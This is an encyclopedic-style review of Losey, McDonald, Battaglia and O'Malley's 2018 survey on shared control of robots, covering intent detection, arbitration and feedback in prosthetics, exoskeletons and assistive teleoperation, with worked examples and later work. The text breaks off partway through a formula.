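# The 2018 survey of intent detection, arbitration and communication in shared control by Losey, McDonald, Battaglia and O'Malley

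## The survey and its three-part framework

*A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* is a survey article about robots that exchange forces with a person while both work on the same task. Dylan Losey, Craig McDonald, Edoardo Battaglia and Marcia O'Malley published it in *Applied Mechanics Reviews* in February 2018. These robots include powered prosthetic hands, exoskeletons that help stroke patients move an arm, and surgical robots that a surgeon controls from a distance. Engineers in these fields often solve similar problems but lack a shared vocabulary. Losey and colleagues offer one based on three questions: how the robot works out what the person is trying to do, how the two divide control of the task, and what information the robot returns to the person.

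O'Malley is a mechanical engineer at Rice University who works on exoskeletons, prosthetic limbs and haptics, the engineering of touch. O'Malley's laboratory built the wrist exoskeleton that is one of the survey's two case studies. Losey and McDonald worked in O'Malley's department, and Battaglia worked at the University of Pisa, where the other case study, a prosthetic hand, originated.

The survey appeared in a special issue that the journal prepared with the *Journal of Mechanisms and Robotics*. The editorial, Dankowicz, Kumar and Krovi (2018), *Special Issue of Applied Mechanics Reviews*, introduces it along with four other reviews, which cover the mathematics of robot dynamics, parallel mechanisms, insect-sized flying robots and machines inspired by origami. The survey was written for mechanical engineers, which helps explain why it describes the person mostly as a source of forces,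 motions and electrical signals. An invited commentary by Schmiedeler and Wensing also focused on engineering. It discussed mechanical design that makes intent easier to detect, and the merits and drawbacks of controllers that switch among a fixed list of modes. Losey and his coauthors replied by pointing to research on intent and arbitration that vary continuously.

### The framework

Physical human-robot interaction, in the strict older usage, means direct contact between a person's body and a robot. Losey and colleagues widen the term to include tasks in which person and robot hold the same object, such as a table they are carrying. They also include remote control with force feedback, in which a person moves a handle, a distant robot copies the motion, and motors in the handle reproduce the forces the robot meets. The robot does not touch the person in either case, but forces still pass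 between them through the table or the handle, so each can sense what the other is doing. With an ordinary joystick, which has no force feedback, the person can push on the machine but the machine cannot push back.

In shared control, a person and a robot both contribute to the control of one task. It lies between manual operation, which has no input from the robot, and full autonomy, which has no input from the person. Their contributions can differ in kind or strength. A person might decide where a robot arm goes while the robot keeps the gripper level, or both might push on the same motion with different strengths.

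The framework divides a shared-control system into intent detection, feedback and arbitration. Intent detection carries information from the person to the robot. Intent means any measurable state of the person, such as a muscle signal, a force or a desired position, that the designer has judged relevant to the task. Feedback, which the survey also calls communication, carries information from the robot to the person by touch, sight or sound. It may concern the environment, such as a cup slipping, or what the robot suggests the person do next. Arbitration is the mechanism that assigns control of the task to the person or the robot.

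Losey and colleagues draw arbitration as a knob between the person and the robot. Turning it toward either partner increases the energy that partner exchanges with the environment. The two flows of information look symmetrical in the drawing, but Losey and colleagues point out that feedback generally just informs the person, whereas detected intent can feed directly into the arbitration and turn the knob.

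One of the survey's short examples is a 2012 system by Mörtl and colleagues, in which a person and a robot move a bulky table together. The robot measures forces and torques and interprets them with a mathematical model of the task (intent detection). A parameter in its controller sets the robot's share of the effort (arbitration). The person feels the robot's contribution through the table, without a separate device (feedback).

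Although the framework is general, most of the survey's examples come from rehabilitation, where devices serve two different purposes. Some compensate for a lost ability. A prosthetic hand or a walking exoskeleton should become, as nearly as possible, part of the user's own control system, and the user will go on wearing it. Other devices train a patient after a stroke or a spinal cord injury, and they succeed when the patient no longer needs them. Having the robot do most of the work therefore suits a prosthesis but may train a patient poorly.

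### A prosthetic hand, part by part

The SoftHand Pro belongs to the first group. It is the prosthetic version of the Pisa/IIT SoftHand, a robotic hand, and has 19 joints, four in each finger and three in the thumb. A single motor drives all of them by pulling one tendon running through the whole hand. Commercial hands usually work differently. The i-Limb Ultra and the Bebionic, for example, have a separate motor for each finger. *Comparison between rigid and soft poly-articulated prosthetic hands in non-expert myo-electric users* (2021) compares both with the SoftHand Pro.

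The SoftHand needs only one motor because people grasp by moving their finger joints in coordinated patterns, called synergies, rather than commanding each joint separately. The SoftHand's tendon reproduces the most common of these patterns. Its elastic ligaments let the other fingers keep closing when one meets the object and stops, so the hand takes the shape of whatever it is holding without any computation.

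This leaves little for the user to command beyond "open" and "close". Two electrodes on the skin of the forearm supply that command by electromyography (EMG), the measurement of the electrical activity of muscles. One sits over a muscle that bends the fingers and the other over a muscle that straightens them. The two muscles are often active together, though, so the controller needs a rule for turning two signals into one movement. Fani, Bianchi and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Myoelectric Controller Performance and Kinematic Behavior*, compared three:

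- Differential control subtracts one signal from the other, after allowing for a threshold on each. The sign of the difference sets the direction and its size sets the speed.
- First-come-first-served control follows whichever signal first passes a threshold. The hand reverses if that signal drops below the threshold while the other is above it.
- The advanced version of first-come-first-served permits a reversal only after both signals have dropped below their thresholds, which prevents accidental changes of direction.

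Suppose the bending muscle is at 40% of its maximum and the straightening muscle at 15%, with equal thresholds of 10%. Differential control closes the hand at a speed set by the 25-point difference. First-come-first-served control closes it faster if the bending muscle passed its threshold first. If the straightening muscle passed its threshold first, the hand opens, even though the user is now mostly trying to close it.

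Fourteen able-bodied volunteers reached for cans of three sizes with their own hand while the electrodes recorded their muscle activity. The SoftHand Pro was fixed to the table behind a screen, with an identical can in its palm, and responded to the same signals. Differential control moved the artificial hand in about 59% of trials, compared with 10% for first-come-first-served and 15% for the advanced version. Results with differential control varied widely between volunteers, and the hand responded in every trial for two of them and in none for two others. Fani and colleagues found that failures were more common in people who had trouble tensing one of the two muscles without the other.

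Losey and colleagues summarise this result by saying that differential control gives the most natural behaviour, which slightly overstates it. Fani's group also scored how closely the artificial fingers followed the real ones, on a scale where 1 means identical motion, and all three rules averaged between 0.80 and 0.88 with no significant difference. Differential control did better because it worked far more often, but the movement looked just as natural when the other rules worked.

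The comparison may also not concern arbitration, where the survey places it. The hand has no plan of its own to compete with the user's. All three rules are ways of inferring what the user wants, and under each of them the robot's only independent contribution is fitting its fingers around the object, which happens mechanically. Losey and colleagues discuss intent detection and arbitration for this hand under a single heading, and they say elsewhere that interpreting intent begins to blur the line between the two.

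Feedback is the main difficulty, because a user of an ordinary EMG-controlled hand cannot feel what it is holding and has to watch it. The survey cites this lack of feedback as one reason people give up their prostheses. The SoftHand Pro's controller added to the difficulty. Fu and Santello (2018) reported in *Improving Fine Control of Grasping Force during Hand–Object Interactions* that the controller then in use gave very limited fine control of grip force, so even a user who felt the force perfectly might have struggled to adjust it.

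The Pisa researchers and their collaborators tried two kinds of touch feedback, vibration and a cuff around the upper arm. With vibration, able-bodied users reported less mental effort in one study and could tell textures apart in another. The cuff has two motors that tighten a band of fabric as the hand grips harder, and users could judge the grip force from the squeeze. It was less clear whether the cuff helped them hold things. In *Influence of force feedback on grasp force modulation in prosthetic applications*, Godfrey, Bianchi and colleagues (2016) had people lift an object of varying weight with their own hand, with the SoftHand Pro alone, and with the SoftHand Pro and the cuff. Overall grip force seemed to be lower with the cuff, but the survey states plainly that the difference was not statistically significant. The cuff also did not help people match their grip to the weight.

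A later test with a redesigned cuff barely changes the earlier conclusion. In *Evaluating the effect of non-invasive force feedback on prosthetic grasp force modulation* (2023), Barontini, Van Straaten and colleagues asked five people with limb loss and 19 able-bodied people to squeeze a cylinder repeatedly with moderate force, with their sight and hearing largely blocked. They measured consistency as the share of variation in a group's force curves that a single underlying pattern could explain. For the people with limb loss, this share was 83% with the cuff, 81% without it and 95% with their sound hand. The cuff made no substantial difference in the able-bodied group either.

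Two participants who normally wore a body-powered hook improved from 69% to 83%, while the three who already used an EMG-controlled hand fell slightly, from 89% to 84.5%. Barontini and colleagues suggest that feedback helps people who have not yet learned how their muscle signals translate into grip, and helps less once they have. This is plausible, but two people are too few to establish it. The survey calls feedback to the person essential, but the evidence for this hand supports only the weaker claim that a cuff may help beginners.

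Losey and colleagues say that the SoftHand Pro was developed over several years without the framework in mind, and that they applied the three headings to it afterwards. The case therefore shows that the headings can describe an existing device and make its weak point easy to find, but not that an engineer who starts from them will build a better one.

### Where the survey stands among others

The term "shared control" dates from the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it for systems that inferred what an operator wanted and adjusted the command to match. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, also in space robotics, and many authors have used the two interchangeably since.

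*A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, by Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), defines shared control more narrowly than Losey and colleagues do. Abbink's group counted 348 publications containing "shared control" in one engineering database for 1966 to 1999, and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016, and complained that there was still no agreement on what the phrase meant. Their definition requires person and robot to act at the same time, in one cycle of perception and action, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes traded control, in which the two take turns. Losey and colleagues include a wheelchair whose user picks a destination from a list and then leaves the driving to the machine. Abbink's group also covers a wider range of topics, including cars, surgery, brain-machine interfaces and learning, and gives design rules, while Losey's group mainly gives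 categories.

In *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues call the 2018 survey the closest earlier work to their own, but note that it deals mostly with medicine and rehabilitation. Both papers count remote control with force feedback as physical interaction. Selvaggio and colleagues distinguish shared control, in which a human sets the robot's level of autonomy, from shared autonomy, in which the robot adjusts it. Losey and colleagues call both shared control.

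None of these surveys was designed to measure how common each approach is. Losey and colleagues say that their review is not exhaustive and that they chose examples to show the range of approaches. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Losey co-authored, does include counts. The team searched three leading general robotics venues for 2020 to 2024, found 405 papers, and kept 195 after screening. Of these, 32 used input blending, which combines the person's command and the robot's into one, often as a weighted average, and 22 inferred the person's intent or goal. The largest category was optimization, with 41. Assistive robotics was the most common application, with 49 papers, and medical robotics was third, with 35, so the 2018 survey's focus on healthcare was less narrow than it may look. The count omits specialised journals and several large conferences,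 including the main one on human-robot interaction.

Hagenow and colleagues also counted the participants in the experiments. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, usually because they had no user study or only an informal demonstration by the authors. The median among the rest was 10, so Fani's experiment was fairly large, with fourteen young volunteers who all had both hands.

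## How a robot infers what a person intends

Losey and colleagues divide intent detection into three design choices: what to treat as the person's intent, how to measure it, and how to interpret the measurement. The choices are partly independent because sensors often can't directly measure the quantity the robot needs. For instance, a sensor in a handle measures force, but the robot's controller may need an estimate of where the person wants the handle to go.

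### What counts as intent

The simplest kind of intent is a yes-or-no trigger. For example, a brain signal can start a prosthetic arm's movement, which the arm then completes automatically. Other devices pick from a list. One leg device in the survey assigns its wearer to one of eight states related to sitting, standing and walking, and many prosthetic hands offer a set of preset grasps. Intent can also be a continuous quantity, such as the position a person wants to reach, the torque at the elbow, or the path a robotic walker's user is about to take.

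Losey and colleagues cover all of these with one definition, based on how the body produces movement. The brain plans, nerves carry commands, muscles contract, joints turn and the hand pushes on something. Each stage has measurable quantities that reflect what the person is trying to do, and these quantities depend on one another. Kiguchi and Hayashi's arm exoskeleton, one of the survey's examples, uses four: muscle activity, the joint torque it should produce, the resulting force at the hand, and the hand's acceleration. In theory, a designer with good enough models could measure any one quantity and calculate the rest.

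### Measuring it

The earliest signals of a person's intent come from the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, or on the surface of the brain if a patient has had surgery. Muscle signals come next, and electromyography (EMG) records them. Pressure sensors on the skin can also detect a muscle bulging, and ultrasound can image the deep forearm muscles that move the fingers, which skin electrodes pick up poorly. Force and motion come last. A load cell, the usual force sensor, can measure forces and torques in all six directions, but it is expensive and fragile.

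Forces and motion are less noisy and much more reliable than signals from deep inside the body, but they arrive later and carry no information about how the body planned the action. For example, someone can push on a handle with 10 N while the arm is relaxed or while tensing opposing muscles. The load cell gives the same reading both times, although the tensed arm is much stiffer.

Lateness matters less if the movement is predictable. The survey also describes work by Corteville and colleagues, who assumed that the speed of a reaching hand rises and falls in a smooth bell-shaped curve. Their robot fits this curve to the motion so far and uses it to estimate the speed the person intends. The method works only if the motion is entirely the person's own, which they also assumed.

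### Interpreting muscle and brain signals

Classification is a common way to interpret muscle signals. The user makes each grasp several times while electrodes record muscle activity, and an algorithm learns which pattern of activity goes with which grasp. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the standard algorithms, finds the weighted sum of signal features that best separates the grasps. Classification suits a short list of grasps but does not measure how hard the user is trying.

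Some designers make the robot's torque proportional to the strength of the muscle signal. Lenzi and colleagues did this with an elbow exoskeleton and relied on wearers to adjust their muscle activity until the arm moved as they wanted. This keeps the controller very simple, but Losey and colleagues point out that it disturbs the wearer's natural control of the muscles.

Sarac, Koyas and colleagues (2013), in *Brain Computer Interface based Robotic Rehabilitation with Online Modification of Task Speed*, used a classifier to measure intention on a continuous scale. Certain EEG rhythms weaken or strengthen when a person imagines moving. The classifier uses these changes to tell "move" from "rest" and gives a probability for each. Sarac's group took the probability of "move" as the patient's level of intention and used it to set the speed of a robot-assisted exercise. If the top speed were 10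 cm/s and speed were proportional to this probability, a probability of 0.8 would move the arm at 8 cm/s.

However, a probability of 0.8 is the classifier's estimate of how likely it is that the patient is imagining movement, not a measure of how hard the patient is trying. A patient with a noisy EEG could try very hard and still get a slow robot. Losey and colleagues call the mapping "slightly artificial" but like it as a way to keep patients engaged, and for that purpose it may be enough that trying usually speeds the robot up. *Design and Comparative Evaluation of a BCI-based Upper Extremity Robotic Rehabilitation Protocol* (Koyas, Sarac and colleagues, 2015) later compared several protocols based on brain signals, but on healthy volunteers, whose signals may be easier to classify than a stroke patient's.

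### Reading a position from a force

Ge and colleagues, another of the survey's examples, start from the force at the robot's hand and estimate where the person wants that hand to be. They model the person as a mass attached to a spring and a damper, and take the spring's rest position as the intended position. If the robot is holding the hand somewhere else, the spring pulls towards the target, and the sensor measures the pull. When the hand is still, the mass and the damper contribute nothing, and the model reduces to

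x_d = x + f/k

where x_d is the intended position, x the present position, f the force the person applies and k the stiffness of the spring. Suppose the hand is at 0.30 m, the person pushes with 10 N, and the robot's model has a stiffness of 200 N/m. The intended position is then 0.30 + 10/200 = 0.35 m. If the arm's true stiffness is only 100 N/m, the person was actually aiming for 0.40 m. The robot has misread the intent by 5 cm, even though its force sensor was perfectly accurate.

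The robot cannot detect this mistake from a single force reading, because a relaxed arm aiming far away and a tense arm aiming nearby can both produce 10 N. Measuring how the force changes as the hand moves helps. If the hand moves 1 cm closer to the target and the force drops by 2 N, the stiffness must be 200 N/m, provided the person has not changed targets. Ge's group used a neural network to learn the person's dynamics, and Li and Ge later extended the method to update the network during the interaction, since people constantly stiffen and relax.

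Wang and colleagues used the same kind of model in a robot that shakes hands. The person grips a metal rod with a force sensor behind it, and the robot continually estimates the mass, damping and stiffness of the person's arm. It labels each as low or high and uses the labels to decide whether the person is leading the handshake or passively following. Wang's group therefore uses stiffness as evidence of intent, whereas Ge's group has to account for stiffness before inferring intent.

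Erden and Tomiyama infer intent without modelling the person's arm. They add up the force that the robot's controller applies between one moment of rest and the next to calculate how much momentum the person delivered, then shift the robot's target position in proportion. The designer has to choose the proportion by hand, so the method still relies on a guess about the person.

### Is it really intent?

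The survey lets the designer decide which states count as intent, which makes intent something engineers can measure. But a robot can detect intent perfectly, in the survey's sense, and still be wrong about what the person wants. Suppose the designer has chosen force, and someone pushes a tray sideways to stop a cup from sliding off. The robot correctly detects the sideways push but has no information about the cup. It must separately infer the objective, which is what the person wants from the task as a whole.

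The definition is least reliable for people with impairments, which is a serious limitation for a survey centred on rehabilitation. Some leg exoskeletons estimate the torque at the wearer's knee and add a fixed multiple of it, on the assumption that the torque people produce reflects the torque they want. Losey and colleagues concede that designers must apply such assumptions carefully when an impairment limits a person's control over the force. In the spring example, a patient who wants to reach 0.35 m but can only push with 2 N would appear to want to reach only 0.31 m. The robot would also treat an involuntary contraction as intent.

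### The commentary and the reply

Schmiedeler and Wensing's commentary discussed the use of models, as well as mechanical design and mode-switching controllers, according to the editorial of the *Special Issue of Applied Mechanics Reviews*.

Series elastic actuation, which the survey covers, shows how mechanical design can help a robot measure force. The designer puts a spring between the motor and the person's joint, and the robot calculates the force from the spring's compression, without a load cell. If a spring of 50 N/mm shortens by 2 mm, the force is 100 N. The 5 cm error above is a fair argument for getting models right as well. Schmiedeler has also presented a project on inferring what an exoskeleton's wearer intends from simplified models of movement (*Using Template Models to Identify Exoskeleton User Intent*, 2022).

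Engineers call a mode-switching controller a finite-state machine. An exoskeleton might have modes for sitting, standing and walking, and switch from sitting to standing when the wearer leans forward. Engineers can test each mode and each switch separately, and the wearer can learn what to expect. But the wearer may want to do something that none of the modes covers, and a signal that hovers around the threshold for switching can make the device switch back and forth.

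The continuous methods that Losey and his coauthors pointed to in reply remove the gaps between modes, but the designer still decides which variable to use. A robot that can represent any desired position still cannot represent a wish to move slowly. Modes and continuous methods also combine well. In a doctoral thesis on assistive robots, Quere built skills such as pouring a drink as finite-state machines that switch modes based on distance, contact force or a signal from the user. The user still decides continuously how much to pour.

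### Inferring a goal with cameras and language models

*A review on interaction control for contact robots through intent detection* (2022) covers later work on reading intent from contact forces. But in much recent research, the robot uses input from a joystick and a camera to infer which object the person wants. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues classified, 54 used joysticks and similar devices for input, 44 used haptic devices, and 23 used physiological signals such as EMG. Only three used large language models, the first in 2024.

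The three systems below use hand controllers that give no force feedback, so they fall outside the survey's definition of physical interaction. They are still useful evidence about inference because each addresses the survey's problem of working out what a person wants from a measurable signal.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, kept a fixed list of six possible goals and improved the evidence for choosing among them. Their system combines the direction of the joystick with the operator's gaze, which an eye tracker on the screen records. It starts by giving each item a probability of one in six and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose the operator's gaze is three times as likely, and the joystick motion twice as likely, if the operator wants item A rather than any other item. One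 update raises the probability of A from 17% to 55%, and a second identical one raises it to 88%. Their rule includes some smoothing, which this example omits. The method treats every moment as new evidence, so a long look at the wrong item could give that item a high probability.

Twenty participants used a robot arm to take three items out of a bin in a set order. Picking up an item with Genua and colleagues' system took 4.40 seconds on average, compared with 11.22 and 24.70 seconds with two earlier methods. The system reached 90% confidence in a target after 2.60 seconds. Participants did not rate it significantly differently from the faster earlier method, which must be given the target in advance and leaves the operator in full control until the arm is close. It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from better inference, because the systems also divided control differently and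 Genua and colleagues did not test theirs without gaze.

A fixed list becomes a serious problem when the right answer is missing from it. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, built a system called VOSA that makes its own list from a camera on the robot's wrist. The software removes the table from the image, counts the remaining objects with an off-the-shelf detector, and groups the visible points into that many clusters. The centre of each cluster is a possible goal. Each goal then gets a score:

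score = 0.3 × (agreement with the joystick) + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

When the joystick is pushed fully, agreement is 1 if it points straight at the object and 0 if it points at a right angle to that direction. If distance is in metres, an object 0.5 m straight ahead scores 0.72 and another 0.1 m off to the side scores 0.63, so the system picks the object ahead.

Eighteen people tried VOSA, plain joystick control, and an older kind of assistance that used the same scoring but took its list of goals from the designers. In one task, the target stood behind and between two other objects, and the designers' list contained only those two. The older system kept pulling the robot towards them. "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" one participant said. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their frustration at 5.28 with that system, 2.11 with VOSA and 1.61 with no assistance, and nobody preferred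 the older system for this task. Belsare and colleagues designed the task to make the older system fail, so the result is better evidence of the harm a missing goal does than of how often goals go missing. When they gave the older system a complete list in a simple pick-and-place task, VOSA did about as well as it did.

VOSA also combines discrete and continuous methods. It moves through four modes (looking for objects, grasping, placing, and looking again), and while grasping and placing it continuously blends the person's commands with the robot's. Three of the 18 participants preferred plain joystick control in every task.

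Unlike these two systems, *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, a model trained on both images and text. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, infers what the person wants to do with an object as well as which object it is. In the paper's example, a person moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot. The pot is the sensible place to pour the pasta, but a method based on distance can easily choose the laptop if it is closer.

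CASPER works in the background while the person drives the robot. It first asks the model to list plausible actions, each a skill paired with an object, such as "pour into the pot". The list excludes impossible actions, such as putting something down when the gripper is empty. CASPER then sends the model recent camera images, with marks showing the objects and the gripper's path, and asks which action the person intends. It sends this request several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. With five requests and a threshold of four, for example, it would not offer help if the answers split three to two. The person presses a key to accept or refuse, and the robot takes over only if they accept.

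Thirteen able-bodied people attempted three household-style tasks of two to five steps each. They succeeded in 88.9% of attempts with CASPER, 76.4% when driving the robot entirely themselves, and 40.3% and 45.0% with two older inference methods. The older methods could only handle grasping, so Liu and colleagues had CASPER choose the skill and the older methods choose only the object. All three assisted versions used the same software to carry out the chosen action. The gap of more than 40 points therefore comes mostly from the older methods choosing the wrong object, which is strong evidence that general knowledge about objects helps. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer ones may well do better.

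Accuracy improved with more of the person's driving as input and levelled off at about 100 time steps, so the person still has to do part of each action before the robot helps. CASPER also represents intent only as a skill and an object, which leaves out how someone wants the job done. A person who wants the pasta poured slowly would have to turn down the robot's offer and pour it by joystick.

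## How control is divided between person and robot

Arbitration in CASPER is all or nothing, because the person either accepts CASPER's help or keeps driving. Arbitration can also be much finer, with the person and the robot steering the same motion at once.

Losey and colleagues illustrate this finer kind with arrows for the person's command, the robot's command and a compromise between them. The simplest formula that fits the picture is a weighted average:

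u = a·u_r + (1 − a)·u_h

The person's command is u_h, the robot's is u_r, and a is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose the person steers straight along one axis, u_h = (1, 0), and the robot's command points to one side, u_r = (0.6, 0.8). With a = 0.25 the arm moves along (0.9, 0.2), close to the person's command. With a = 0.75 it moves along (0.7, 0.6). Both results are about 8% shorter than either command, so disagreement slows the arm as well as turning it. Two equal and opposite commands with a = 0.5 would stop it.

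### Four roles

The share a measures how much the robot contributes but not what it is trying to achieve. For that, Losey and colleagues use a scheme that Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet set out in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (2012). It gives each partner a cost function, a quantity that the partner tries to keep low. The cost is made up of error, which is the distance from the target or the intended path, and effort, which is force or muscle activity. The survey assumes that the person always counts their own error and effort. The robot's role depends on what its cost function counts:

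| Role | Counted in the robot's cost |
| --- | --- |
| Co-activity | The robot's own error and effort, on its own subtask |
| Master–slave | The person's error and effort |
| Teacher–student | The person's error and the robot's effort |
| Collaboration | Both partners' error and effort |

A wheelchair by Carlson and Millán is an example of co-activity. It drives forward and avoids obstacles by itself, and the user only makes it turn left or right, using brain signals.

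The survey uses "master–slave", a term from Jarrassé's paper, for a robot that spends any amount of effort to reduce the person's error and effort. Its main examples are virtual fixtures, which are software constraints that guide a surgeon's hand along a path or resist entry to a forbidden region. The category also includes impedance control, which makes a robot respond to displacement like a spring and damper, when the spring pulls the person towards a set path. Despite the name, such a robot may do nearly all the work. This is acceptable in surgery, where the surgeon has to take part anyway, but it gives a rehabilitation patient little reason to try. Jarrassé and colleagues cite two decades of experience with robotic therapy, in which stroke patients improved only when they actively attempted the movement.

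The teacher–student role deals with this by penalizing the robot's effort. In rehabilitation, it usually takes the form of assist-as-needed control, in which the robot gives the least help that lets the patient complete the movement. Some of these controllers reduce the help on a schedule. For example, a robot that cut its force by 10% after every movement would apply about half its original force after seven movements, unless the patient's errors raised it again. Rauter and colleagues built a trainer that can also push able users away from the target to make the exercise harder.

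Carrying a table together is the standard example of collaboration. Evrard and Kheddar's robot runs two controllers at once: a leader that keeps firmly to the planned path and a follower designed to reduce the forces the person feels. The robot's output varies continuously between the two.

Losey and colleagues write that partners in a collaboration consider "their individual errors and efforts", whereas in Jarrassé's scheme, the survey's source, each partner also counts the other's. This difference can change what the robot does. For example, pushing harder might add 5 units to the robot's effort, bring the table 3 units closer to where both partners want it, and reduce the person's effort by 1 unit. Under the original definition, the total the robot tries to minimize changes by 5 − 3 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it pushes. If it counts only its own error and effort, the change is 5 − 3 = +2, so it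 leaves the work to the person. Counting only one's own error and effort is how co-activity is defined, so the original definition of collaboration is the better one to use.

### Why roles should change

Losey and colleagues argue that a robot's role should change during a task, and their main evidence comes from studies of pairs of people. Reed and Peshkin had two people turn a crank to a target position, and blocked their vision so that the partners could communicate only through the forces they felt. Pairs finished faster than individuals and tended to specialise, with one partner moving the crank and the other resisting. In a similar task, Ueha and colleagues found that one partner took over the forces that turned the crank, while the other handled the forces along its radius, which matter more for fine positioning. Feth and colleagues tracked the flow of energy between partners and also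 found that one was active and the other passive. Across these studies, people swapped roles during the task.

The survey concludes that robots should also be able to swap roles if working with them is to resemble working with a person. That is a reasonable design goal, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments show that pairs specialise and are fast, but not that swapping roles causes the speed, and Losey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands the effect. A robot also doesn't tire and can hold a position far more precisely than a human partner, and these differences could matter.

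### What shifts control

The most direct trigger for shifting control is the force the person applies. Li and colleagues' robot leads by default and yields when the person keeps pushing hard against it. Kucukyilmaz and colleagues also treat a large force as a sign that the person wants control, and a small one as permission for the robot to do more. Thobbi and colleagues consider direction as well. If the person consistently pushes the way the robot is already going, the robot becomes more confident in its prediction and takes a larger share of control.

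The force a person applies is easy to measure but ambiguous. A person may push lightly because they are happy with the robot's path or because they are too tired to resist it, and the robot would gain control in either case. In rehabilitation, a light push may mean that the patient needs help, or that the patient has stopped trying and should get less help.

Other systems use a trained classifier. Li and Okamura's system estimates from the operator's motion whether they are trying to follow a virtual fixture or leave it, perhaps to avoid an unexpected obstacle, and stiffens or relaxes the fixture to match. Kulić and Croft estimated a person's alarm from heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity, and made the robot slow down or back away when the person seemed alarmed.

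Control can also shift based on past error, as in Losey and colleagues' own rehabilitation controller, or on the robot's confidence that it knows the person's goal. They trace most of these measures back to trust between person and robot. "Trust" describes the robot's confidence in its predictions reasonably well, but none of these measures shows whether the person trusts the robot.

### Blending by confidence

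The best-known system that uses confidence is policy blending, which Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *Assistive Teleoperation* (2012). It uses the weighted average above, with a robot share that can change from moment to moment. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that nearly every earlier form of assistance is a special case of policy blending, including virtual fixtures and robots that finish a grasp once the hand is close enough.

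The robot first has to predict the goal. The survey says that it does so by "minimum entropy inverse reinforcement learning", but this is a slip, because the original uses the principle of maximum entropy. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. The maximum-entropy version assumes as little as possible beyond what the behaviour shows, and as a result costly paths become exponentially less likely but never impossible. With a simplifying assumption about the shape of the cost function, the probability of each goal is proportional to

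(prior probability) × e^(−extra cost)

The extra cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from here, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. It measures how much of a detour the person has made if that is their goal. For example, two cups might be equally likely at first, and the path so far might have cost 4 units. Cup A is another 5 units away and would have cost 8.5 from the start, so its extra cost is 0.5. Cup B is another 8 units away and would have cost 9 from the start, so its extra cost is 3. The probability that the person is heading for A is then about 92%.

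Dragan and Srinivasa found that a simple penalty, the sum of squared velocities along the path, worked well in practice. They also found that some people head straight for the goal while others move along one axis at a time, which a robot programmed to assume efficient motion treats as a detour.

The robot's share of control rises with its confidence in its prediction, and the designer has to choose how steeply. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid version, which takes a small share even when it is confident, with an aggressive one, which takes a large share even when it isn't. Users preferred the aggressive version for tasks that were very hard to do by direct control, and the timid one when the robot had predicted the wrong goal. On easy tasks, some users liked the small gain in speed and others wanted to stay in charge. These differences help explain why earlier studies had disagreed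 about whether users like autonomy. They are also hard to design for, because the robot can't detect at the time that its prediction is wrong.

### When the average is the wrong answer

Averaging two good commands can produce a bad one, an objection Trautman made in 2015. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the person steers left around it, (−0.6, 0.8), while the robot steers right, (0.6, 0.8), then a = 0.5 gives (0, 0.8), straight into the obstacle. Knowing the goal doesn't remove the problem, since both partners may be heading for the same cup behind the obstacle. A share close to 0 or 1 avoids the collision because one partner's command dominates, but a robot that raises its share smoothly as its confidence grows has to pass through the dangerous values in between.

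In physical interaction, the person can feel the robot pulling the other way and either give in or push harder, whereas with an ordinary joystick they see only that the arm is not going where they steered it.

Trautman's alternative is to calculate the probabilities of the person's and the robot's paths together. Left and right then both remain likely, the path between them is very unlikely, and the robot picks left or right. In an example from the survey that partly anticipates this, Medina and colleagues recorded a person doing a task several times and gave the person more control wherever the recorded paths varied widely, for instance where some went clockwise around an obstacle and others anticlockwise. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* describes a wheelchair that combines the person's input with the robot's at an earlier stage, when it picks the next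 nearby point to drive to, instead of mixing their motor commands.

Javdani and colleagues dropped the average in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). Their robot treats the person's commands as evidence about the goal, assigns a probability to each possible goal, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them. Suppose the person wants one of two boxes, A or B. Heading between them leaves 6 seconds of travel to either box. Heading straight for A leaves 5 seconds if the person wants A and 9 if they want B. At even odds, the robot heads between the boxes because 6 seconds is less than the average of 7. Once the probability of A reaches 90%, heading straight for A averages 5.4 seconds, so the robot does that instead. The robot can therefore help before it knows the goal, whereas a robot using policy blending waits until it is confident.

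The "hindsight" shortcut makes the calculation manageable by having the robot compute its future costs as if it will learn the true goal right after the next step. One drawback is that the robot assigns no value to an action whose only purpose is to find out what the person wants.

People did the task better with hindsight optimization than with policy blending but were not consistently happier with it, according to *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019), which proposes learning the blending rule from data instead. This is probably because the robot chooses the route under hindsight optimization. It won't hit the obstacle, but it may go right when the person wanted to pass on the left.

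### Confidence in the robot's own ability

A robot can correctly infer what someone wants and still do it badly. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself as well as in the user. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), Du, Bowman and Zhang turned this idea into a rule for robots that run on large pretrained models. One model infers from the scene which of a fixed set of instructions the person is carrying out, and a second generates the robot's movements for that instruction.

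To estimate ability, the system has the second model produce four possible movements for the same situation. If they are smooth and close together, confidence in the robot's ability is high, and if they scatter or jerk about, it is low. The robot's share is

a = σ(5(p·q − 0.4) − d)

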